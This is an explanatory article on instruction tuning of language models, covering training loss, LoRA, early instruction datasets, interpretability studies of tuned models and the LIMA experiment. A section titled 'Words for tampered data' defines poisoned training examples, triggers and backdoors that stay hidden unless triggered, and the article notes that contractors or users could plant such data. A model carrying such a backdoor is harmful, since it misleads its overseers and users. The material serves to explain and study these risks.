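# Instruction tuning: how fine-tuning on instructions changes language models, and the security risks of the data

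## What instruction tuning is

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a model that can only continue a piece of text and train it further on instructions paired with good responses, until it answers requests as an assistant would. This stage takes much less time and money than the training before it, but it strongly influences what a model will refuse and how it talks. Anyone who can slip bad examples into the data can influence these behaviours too, so instruction data is a security matter as well as an engineering one.

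### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, much of it from the web. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no other training is called a base model.

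Nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer. On a web page, a question may be followed by its answer, another question, or the options in an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example. The researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters (weights), a few lines of code and asked what the list named C was for. GPT-3 continued with four lettered options, as in a multiple-choice test, and stopped. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions explained in two sentences what the list stored, though not quite correctly. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time. The base model could therefore often produce an answer, but it did not do so consistently.

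Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an everyday example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were "text on a random webpage". GPT-3 also did very badly on a systematic test. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave it plain descriptions of 119 language tasks and scored its output by overlap with reference answers. It scored 6.8 out of 100. Most of its output was irrelevant or repetitive, and it did not stop where it should have.

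Users of base models could get better answers by writing the prompt so that the answer they wanted was also the likely continuation, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the real question. Tuning helped more. Ouyang and colleagues report that human raters preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with such a prompt in 71 percent.

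### How the training works

The training data is a set of pairs, each with an instruction and the response a good assistant would give. The instruction might ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, or for a summary of a pasted article. A person or another model writes the response.

A program then turns each pair into a single string of tokens using a chat template. The template puts a marker before the user's words, another before the assistant's, and usually one at the end of each turn. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) describes these markers as special tokens that give the input the structure of a dialogue. Earlier practice was looser. Wang and colleagues put labels such as "Task:" and "Output:" around their examples, and varied them so that the tuned model would cope with different layouts. Either way, the model receives one sequence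 of tokens, with no separate channel to indicate who is speaking, and has to learn from the examples what the markers mean. Learning to produce the end marker also teaches the model to stop.

Training then proceeds much as in pretraining, with one change. The model still assigns a probability to each next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, the number that training tries to bring down. If x is the instruction with its markers and the response consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

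$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model assigns a probability to each correct response token, given the instruction and the correct tokens before it. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of France, and the response consists of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and they add up to a loss of about 2.30. The product of the three probabilities is 0.1, so a loss of 2.30 means the model would produce this exact reply one time in ten. The full stop adds the most to the loss because the model gave most of its probability to continuing the sentence. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then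 adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 after many such steps, the model would give the reply about two times in three, and the loss would be about 0.38.

Developers average the loss over many examples. The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total loss by the number of response tokens in the whole dataset to avoid a bias from length. Developers conventionally leave the instruction out of the loss, but they don't have to. Shi trained models on the instruction tokens as well and found that this helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples.

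The formula is the pretraining objective applied to different text. It has no term for whether a response is true or safe, so the same rule trains the model to imitate every response in the data, whether careful or harmful.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning the training program may change every weight in the model. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, and each tuned version is a complete new copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to some of them. Where the model has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses

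$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number. B starts at zero, so at the outset the tuned model is identical to the original.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold fewer than 100,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way, which shrank the file saved for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In experiments on newer models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, provided the experimenters chose the settings carefully. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store. So with the amounts of data used in instruction tuning, a person with modest hardware can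 change a model about as thoroughly as its developer can.

### The first instruction datasets

The earliest large instruction datasets reused existing datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Training a Google model with 137 billion parameters on this data produced FLAN. To test whether FLAN could handle new kinds of tasks, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and tested the model only on clusters that they had left out of its training. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples in the prompt. When the researchers trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions,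 the gains on new tasks shrank substantially, so the instructions themselves contributed to the improvement. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, though later small models did not have this problem.

OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in early 2022 with a new source of requests. Ouyang and colleagues took most of them from customers trying out earlier models, and hired 40 contractors to write and judge responses. They used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, another 33,000 to train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning against that model's scores. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data 78 percent of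 the time. Part of that gap must come from the reinforcement learning, but the FLAN-style model also did slightly worse than the version tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. The researchers attribute the FLAN-style model's weaker results to academic datasets leaning towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

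Tuning the largest model on the demonstrations took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

OpenAI did not release its data. A few months later, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public collection of 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with about 5 million examples. Eighty-eight people contributed tasks, many in response to a public call, and other contributors reviewed them. Each task came with a definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of right and wrong answers. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on this collection outscored the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on 119 English tasks that were not in its training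 data. The two papers used different tests, so this need not contradict OpenAI's result about academic data. Each model did best on requests that resembled its training data, which is still a fair first guess about any instruction-tuned model.

All of these datasets took people time to make. The Self-Instruct method of Wang and colleagues removed most of that work by having GPT-3 write its own training data. They began with 175 tasks written by hand. At each step, a program gave GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it generate more. GPT-3 then produced inputs and outputs for the new instructions, and a filter removed instructions too similar to existing ones. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that only 54 percent were valid in every part. Tuning GPT-3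 on this material still raised its score on the earlier test from 6.8 to 39.9, within a point of the first InstructGPT. The researchers suggest that the faulty examples still gave useful guidance because most were in the right format or partly correct. A useful dataset can therefore be made on a small budget, even if nearly half of its examples contain errors.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, showed how cheap instruction tuning had become. The researchers paid less than $500 to have text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, write 52,000 instructions and responses. They then trained Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples in three hours for less than $100. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. In a blind comparison, the student won 90 times and the teacher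 89. Five of the researchers judged the responses, using only single requests, so the result shows that the models performed similarly in ordinary use, not that they were equally capable. Alpaca's replies were short, like its teacher's, and it wrongly gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam. Later in 2023, a dataset called LIMA reduced the number of examples to about a thousand.

### Its place in post-training in 2026

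Most developers now follow instruction tuning with further training. An instruct model is one that has been through instruction tuning, usually with other training on top, and post-training means everything after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning (the usual name for instruction tuning in technical reports), preference training and reinforcement learning.

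Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without a separate model to score them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences, as for InstructGPT, or from a program, such as one that checks whether the answer to a math problem is right.

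*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the full sequence. Its "Think" models, built for explicit reasoning, and its "Instruct" models, built for conversation, both go through instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The datasets have grown much larger since Alpaca. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million instruction tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The instruction tuning examples include about 300,000 from a collection of chats and 228,000 that show the model how to use software tools.

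Other developers arrange the stages differently. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for European Portuguese that went through instruction tuning and then DPO on 478,000 pairs. Instruction tuning took 76 hours on 64 processors, and DPO took 12 hours on the same machines. In Apertus 1.5, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), reinforcement learning comes between instruction tuning and DPO. The Olmo team also released a line of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning. When developers include instruction tuning, it normally comes first, and the later stages build on the behavior the model learned from it.

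### Words for tampered data

Models pick up some of those habits by accident. The first version of the instruction data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had 939,344 prompts, some of which mentioned a model's knowledge cutoff date. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that models trained on these prompts made up cutoff dates for themselves and began replies with "As an AI language model", so the developers removed the prompts from a later version.

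Nobody had planted those prompts, but a contractor could plant some deliberately, as could a user whose chats end up in the training set. Researchers describe such tampering with a few terms borrowed from computer security. A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves, and a clean example is one that nobody has tampered with. A trigger is a word, phrase or other feature of the input that switches on a planted behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present, so the model seems normal to anyone who does not know the trigger. Poisoned examples don't need a trigger, since some attackers want to change the model's behaviour on all inputs.

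The attack success rate is the share of test inputs meant to produce the planted behaviour that actually do. If testers put the trigger into 200 questions and the model gives the planted reply to 170 of them, the rate is 85 percent. For a backdoor, testers also have to run the model on inputs without the trigger, because a planted reply that appears there as well is not a backdoor and is much easier to notice.

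## What changes in the model's outputs and inner workings

To find out what instruction tuning changes, researchers give the base model and the tuned model the same text and compare first their output tokens and then their inner workings.

### Comparing outputs token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The chat version had been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the chat model a question and had it write a reply, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the question and everything the chat model had written so far, then checked how the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal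 if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal and only 7.8 percent were shifted. The shifted share was similarly low, at roughly 5 to 7 percent, when the analysis included two models that had been through instruction tuning alone.

Most of the shifted tokens set the tone or layout of a reply, such as "Thank" and "Hello" at the start, "Here" before a list, and "Remember" before a closing piece of advice. Words that introduce refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shift often. Words that carry facts mostly don't shift, and in one reply the answer "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. The chat model and the base model differ most at the beginning of a reply. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice ranks on average among the base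 model's top five.

Lin and colleagues read this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. But at every position in this test, the base model was given the chat model's reply so far. A 200-token reply would contain about 16 shifted tokens, and each one changes the context for the rest of the reply. If the first word is "sorry", the base model will probably go on to refuse as well. The two models could therefore write completely different replies on their own, even if only a small share of tokens shifted in this test.

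Other kinds of training also shift few tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same measure to reasoning and math questions, and found 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choices even less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter math model through reinforcement learning and found that most token probabilities barely moved, while a small set moved more and more as training went on. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to get more answers right, not to change the style. The small number of shifted tokens therefore does not show that a change is superficial, and which tokens shifted is stronger evidence.

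Training can change most of a model's weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared several post-trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with the original and found that about 98 percent of the weights had changed in each.

### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If tuning mostly supplies a style, a prompt might supply it too. Lin and colleagues put the same 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, before every question to a base model. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. The sample answers open in a friendly way, list their points and end with a summary. One question asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains what is wrong with that and suggests something better.

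GPT-4 rated replies to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful or provocative ones. With a simple template and no examples, the smaller Llama 2 base model averaged 2.90. The URIAL prompt raised its average to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47, and its safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, without changing its weights. Two stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their tuned versions. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 4.74 against 4.67, and Mistral 7B scored 4.63 against 4.44.

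These results did not hold up well on other models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer, base with prompt | First answer, instruct | Follow-up, base with prompt | Follow-up, instruct |
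|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt beat tuning only on first answers, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had also used. It did worse on follow-ups partly because it contains no example of one. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to its three examples, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the instruct model's 7.73.

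The instruct models in the table had gone through their developers' full post-training, so the gap is not due to instruction tuning alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared prompting and instruction tuning on the same sets of 3 to 4,000 examples. With good examples, the two methods did about equally well on first answers, but tuning did clearly better on follow-ups.

They also found that much of the prompt's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues picked tokens. Their program always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. When the program sampled more freely, the base model did much worse, while the instruct model scored about the same under every setting. Lin and colleagues' rankings don't show this difference, because a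 token can rank first in both models with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other. Tuning makes the model reliably give good replies that the base model gives only some of the time, as GPT-3 did with the question about the list named C.

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which its layers update one after another. Each layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and brings in information from those with high weights. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Researchers think these networks store much of a model's factual knowledge.

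Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared two base models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA and Mistral, with their instruction-tuned versions, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. They began with how much each word of the prompt influences the reply. The importance of a prompt token x for a reply token y is the amount by which the probability of y falls when x is missing:

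$$I(x, y) = p(y \mid \text{context}) - p(y \mid \text{context without } x)$$

The researchers estimated these values for all pairs of tokens and combined them into a score that is high when a prompt token influences many parts of the reply. On questions from the LIMA dataset, the words of the instruction averaged 1.56 for Vicuna and 1.27 for LLaMA. Vicuna's average was 1.62 when its reply did what the user had asked and 1.28 when it did not. The pattern was the same on two other sets of questions. The tuned model's replies therefore depend more consistently on the instruction, but this evidence is correlational, so the dependence may not be why the model follows instructions.

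Wu and colleagues used the weights to work out which pairs of words each attention head links most strongly. They compared 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", with 3,000 ordinary verbs. For each verb, they looked at the heads whose links to it had changed after instruction tuning and calculated the share that had gained links. A share of 50 percent means that as many heads lost links as gained them. In the first eight layers of LLaMA, the share averaged 66 percent for instruction verbs and 50 percent for ordinary ones. The figures for Mistral were 69 and 53 percent. In later layers, the differences were small enough to be chance.

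Wu and colleagues have weaker evidence on the feed-forward networks. They extracted the main directions in each network's weights, listed the words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT judge what the words had in common and which tasks they would suit. After tuning, the share of directions suited to writing rose from 51.5 to 53.5 percent and the share suited to coding rose from 28.6 to 29.5 percent, while the share suited to translation fell by a point. The proportions of directions related to grammar, word formation and meaning stayed the same. They conclude that tuning adapts existing knowledge to the tasks users ask for, but the changes are small and depend on how ChatGPT interpreted the word lists.

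### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A model can draw on facts stored in its weights or on facts in the prompt. When the two disagree, a few attention heads largely determine which one it uses. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) used such conflicts to test whether tuning replaces the heads responsible for a behaviour or only changes how strongly they act. It tested the base and instruct versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt made a false statement and then repeated it up to the false word. For example, one stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeated the sentence but stopped just before the name of the sport.

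The base models repeated the false answer on 65 to 87 percent of prompts, but the instruct models did so on only 22 to 37 percent. Tuning made them rely more on their own memory, which is perhaps surprising, since tuning is supposed to make models do what the prompt asks. But the effect nearly vanished when the researchers spread the same falsehood over a short passage with invented evidence, such as Messi's career in the NBA. Every model, base or instruct, then gave the false answer at least 88 percent of the time. An application that feeds web pages to an instruct model therefore gets some protection from an unsupported false sentence, but almost none from a well-written false article.

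To find the heads involved, Pandere and colleagues calculated how far a small change in each head's output would move the model from the remembered answer towards the one in the prompt. They ranked the heads by this measure and compared the top-ranked heads before and after tuning. Their overlap score is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads score 8/12, or 0.67.

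The overlap in heads was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, far above chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an overlap above 0.6 as the same set of heads and one below 0.3 as a new set, so Qwen is right at the upper cutoff. The connections between components changed more, with overlaps of 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54.

They then disabled the five heads that did most to bring in the prompt's answer. This cut the base models' share of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the same layers made almost no difference. The drop was smaller in the instruct models, partly because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. So the same heads bring in the prompt's answer in both versions, and tuning weakens their effect. The researchers gave both versions plain text without a chat template, which is not the instruct models' usual format,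 so the experiment does not show how those models treat a false statement marked as the user's.

### How a model represents an instruction

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for a representation of the instruction inside the model. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released the base model, the version after instruction tuning and the version after DPO. The tasks came in pairs with the same questions but different instructions. For example, the model had to give either the comparative or the opposite of an adjective.

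The researchers used a method called patching. They first ran the model on the full prompt and saved its internal vectors at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They then ran it on just the question, preceded by a meaningless filler token, and replaced the filler's vectors with the saved ones. If the right answer rose in the model's ranking, the saved vectors must have carried the instruction.

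The right answer became more likely, so the model had already condensed the instruction into a few vectors before it reached the question. Vectors from two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, so methods that test one component at a time can miss part of the mechanism.

The base models formed such vectors too. In both base and tuned models, a simple classifier could identify the task an instruction described from these vectors with more than 98 percent accuracy. A base model therefore represents the task an instruction describes, even when it does not perform it.

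To see what tuning adds, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how information flows from the end of the instruction to the answer, following the strongest attention at each layer. The early layers used nearly the same attention heads for every task, while the later layers used different heads for different tasks. The researchers conclude that the instruction's vectors select which later components, or circuit, will handle the question, and that tuning gives the vectors this role. For example, when the task was finding opposites, the most effective layers for patching included the last two of the sixteen in the tuned models but were mostly the first two in the base model. These results come from models with 1 billion parameters and a handful of simple tasks, and the base model also showed some of the same division between early and late layers. The evidence that the base model represents the instruction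 is much stronger than the evidence about how tuning makes use of it.

### What the model learns from the instruction text

If a base model can already represent an instruction, the wording of the instructions in the training data may matter less than the responses. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested this by damaging the instructions but not the responses. They combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions in none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. The damage took six forms: removing words like "the" and "of", or shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They tuned Llama and Qwen base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the results.

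Damaging the instructions did almost no harm to the model's performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the largest Llama model scored 78.1 percent after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6 percent when every instruction was damaged. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 81.8 percent with clean instructions and 81.7 percent with damaged ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words in every instruction of one dataset. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did at least as well on reasoning and math after tuning on the shuffled instructions as it did after tuning on the originals.

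However, these tests are not very sensitive to instruction tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.8 percent on MMLU both before any tuning and after tuning on clean data. The test prompts also included solved examples, which show the task even without an instruction, and a shuffled instruction still contains its key words. When the researchers replaced "correct" in a test question with "following", the largest Llama model, tuned on damaged instructions, got the answer wrong. The experiment shows that tuning doesn't need well-formed instructions, but it doesn't show that their content has no effect on the model's answers.

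In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim trained base models on responses alone, without instructions. The models could then respond to a wide range of instructions much as instruction-tuned ones do. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with prompts. Mistral 7B did almost as well with only the three answers from the URIAL prompt (6.94) as with the questions and answers together (6.99). With only the questions, it did worse than with no examples. But its score dropped to 5.04 when each answer followed the wrong question, so the match between question and answer matters when both are present.

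In the FLAN experiments, by contrast, training without instructions worked much less well. The type of response may explain the difference. Many of FLAN's training responses were short labels, such as "positive" for a film review, and a model can't easily infer the task from a label without the instruction. It can learn much more about what users want from an assistant's full reply. With modern instruction data, then, the model probably learns mostly from the responses, so someone who can alter only the responses could still change its behavior considerably.

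Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, offer less direct evidence, on how models use words they have already seen in the prompt. They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model sorted nouns into living and nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. They measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and how much this margin grew from a noun's first appearance to its fourth.

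In the base models, the margin grew by 5.0 to 6.9, regardless of how many words came in between. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. Most instruct models gained less, and their gain usually shrank with distance. In two of them, repetition made the right answer less likely. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15 percent of their gain, so most of it had come from seeing the answers. Disabling the ten attention heads most closely tied to the effect cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62 in Llama 3's base model, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the instruct version.

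Ren and Wang describe this as a change from automatic to controlled processing, terms from psychology. In plainer terms, base models mostly continue the patterns in their prompt, and instruct models do so less. That fits Pandere and colleagues' experiment, in which false sentences influenced tuned models less. Together with Wu and colleagues' results, it suggests that tuned models give more weight to the instruction and less to repetition elsewhere in the prompt. Ren and Wang cannot tell how much of the change came from instruction tuning and how much from later preference training.

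### Reused parts and new ones

Most of this work finds that tuning reuses what the base model already has. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for facts in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ran models on true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seattle is in France", and copied internal vectors from the true case into the false one to see where this changed the model's verdict. The maps of where this worked were almost identical for the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of 0.98 or more on seven sets of statements.

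But tuning does more than adjust existing parts of the model. Du and colleagues found that vectors from the base model nearly always worked when moved into the tuned model, while vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. *Layer by Layer*, a study of more than 60 language tasks, likewise found that base models already encoded some tasks, while others benefited greatly from instruction tuning.

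The studies also place the changes in different layers. Wu and colleagues found the gain in links to instruction verbs in the early layers, and Pandere and colleagues found reweighted heads in the later ones. Both can be right, since a model has to process an instruction before it can produce an answer. Ren and Wang's results are harder to explain by simple reweighting, because the heads that produced the base model's gain had almost no effect in the instruct model. Those heads could still be present, with later layers overriding them, but the researchers leave the cause open.

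The experiments that disable heads or move vectors all used models with at most 9 billion parameters. The larger models in this section were studied only by testing their outputs or comparing their weights. Size may well matter, because in the Qwen 2.5 family, the benefit of repetition in Ren and Wang's sorting task stayed about the same across base models of every size, but in instruct models it shrank steadily as size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and became negative in the largest.

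A model's refusals seem to depend more on post-training than its knowledge of facts does. Du and colleagues found a direction for refusal by averaging a model's internal vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference. They found a direction for truthfulness in the same way, using true and false statements. Post-training left the truthfulness direction nearly the same but changed the refusal direction. The tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect in the tuned model.

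## Why a small dataset can be enough

If a base model already represents instructions and holds most of the facts an assistant needs, a small set of examples might be enough to turn it into one. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities tested this idea with a thousand examples.

### The LIMA experiment

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of response, so they dropped forum answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

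The test used 300 new prompts, 230 written by a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit. Each model wrote one reply to each prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's reply with another model's and chose the better one, or said neither was better. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better on 43 percent of prompts against GPT-4, 46 percent against Claude, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won on the other 57 percent. LIMA also tended to beat a version of Alpaca of the same size, which had 52 times as much training data.

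Adding a few examples to LIMA's training data had large effects. The original data contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, it failed on one of 46 turns. Six examples with unusual formatting demands, such as a product page with set headings, were enough for the model to write a structured marketing plan, although none of the examples contained one.

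Zhou and colleagues found that adding more examples of the same kind did not improve a model's replies. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data and had ChatGPT grade its replies from 1 to 6. The grades stayed level even when the dataset grew 16-fold. Filtering the answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something.

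### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain these results. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in many formats, such as a forum thread, an exam paper or a news story, and tuning selects the helpful reply. The researchers add that if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

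The hypothesis is about where abilities come from and the corollary is about how much data tuning needs, so either could be true without the other. A model might learn algebra in pretraining and still need 100,000 examples to use it reliably. A small dataset might also teach something new, such as the name of a product launched last week. LIMA is direct evidence that little data can be enough, at least for the prompts in its test. A thousand examples also seem too few to have taught the model so much, which supports the hypothesis, but only indirectly.

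A simplified calculation shows how so few could be enough. Suppose a base model's odds of answering a request as an assistant, instead of continuing the text in some other way, are 1 to 1,000, and each training example doubles them. After n examples, the odds are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{2^n}{1000}$$

Suppose the odds that a model shows a behaviour start at 1 to 1,000, and each training example doubles them. Ten examples make the odds about even, and twenty raise them to about 1,000 to 1. If the odds had started at 1 to a million, reaching 1,000 to 1 would take only ten more examples. If training works this way, a few examples can bring out even a rare behaviour, as long as the base model shows it sometimes. But examples about other things don't make a fact that the model has never encountered more likely.

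Real training does not double the odds at a steady rate. How much one example changes them depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and on how often the example is repeated. Zhou and colleagues went through their examples up to 15 times and chose the final version by hand from between the fifth and tenth pass. They could not rely on the usual measure of progress, how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, because it got worse while the replies kept improving. Variety also matters, since ten recipes may do a lot for requests about cooking and little for requests about law, and the tenth recipe probably adds less than the first. The starting odds also differ between prompts, and some are far better than 1 to 1,000.

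### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the claim about abilities by restricting what training could change. A language model's last layer, the output layer, is a single matrix that turns the final internal vector into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only this layer of Llama 2 base models to match the chat versions' next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The earlier layers processed the input exactly as before, so only the choice of tokens could change. They call whatever a model can learn this way superficial knowledge.

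These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The harm score rates replies to harmful requests, and lower is better.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Math problems solved | True and informative answers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

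Across this model and a larger one with 13 billion parameters, the new output layer recovered 58 percent of the chat version's gain in math, 78 percent of its gain in truthfulness and all of its gain in safety.

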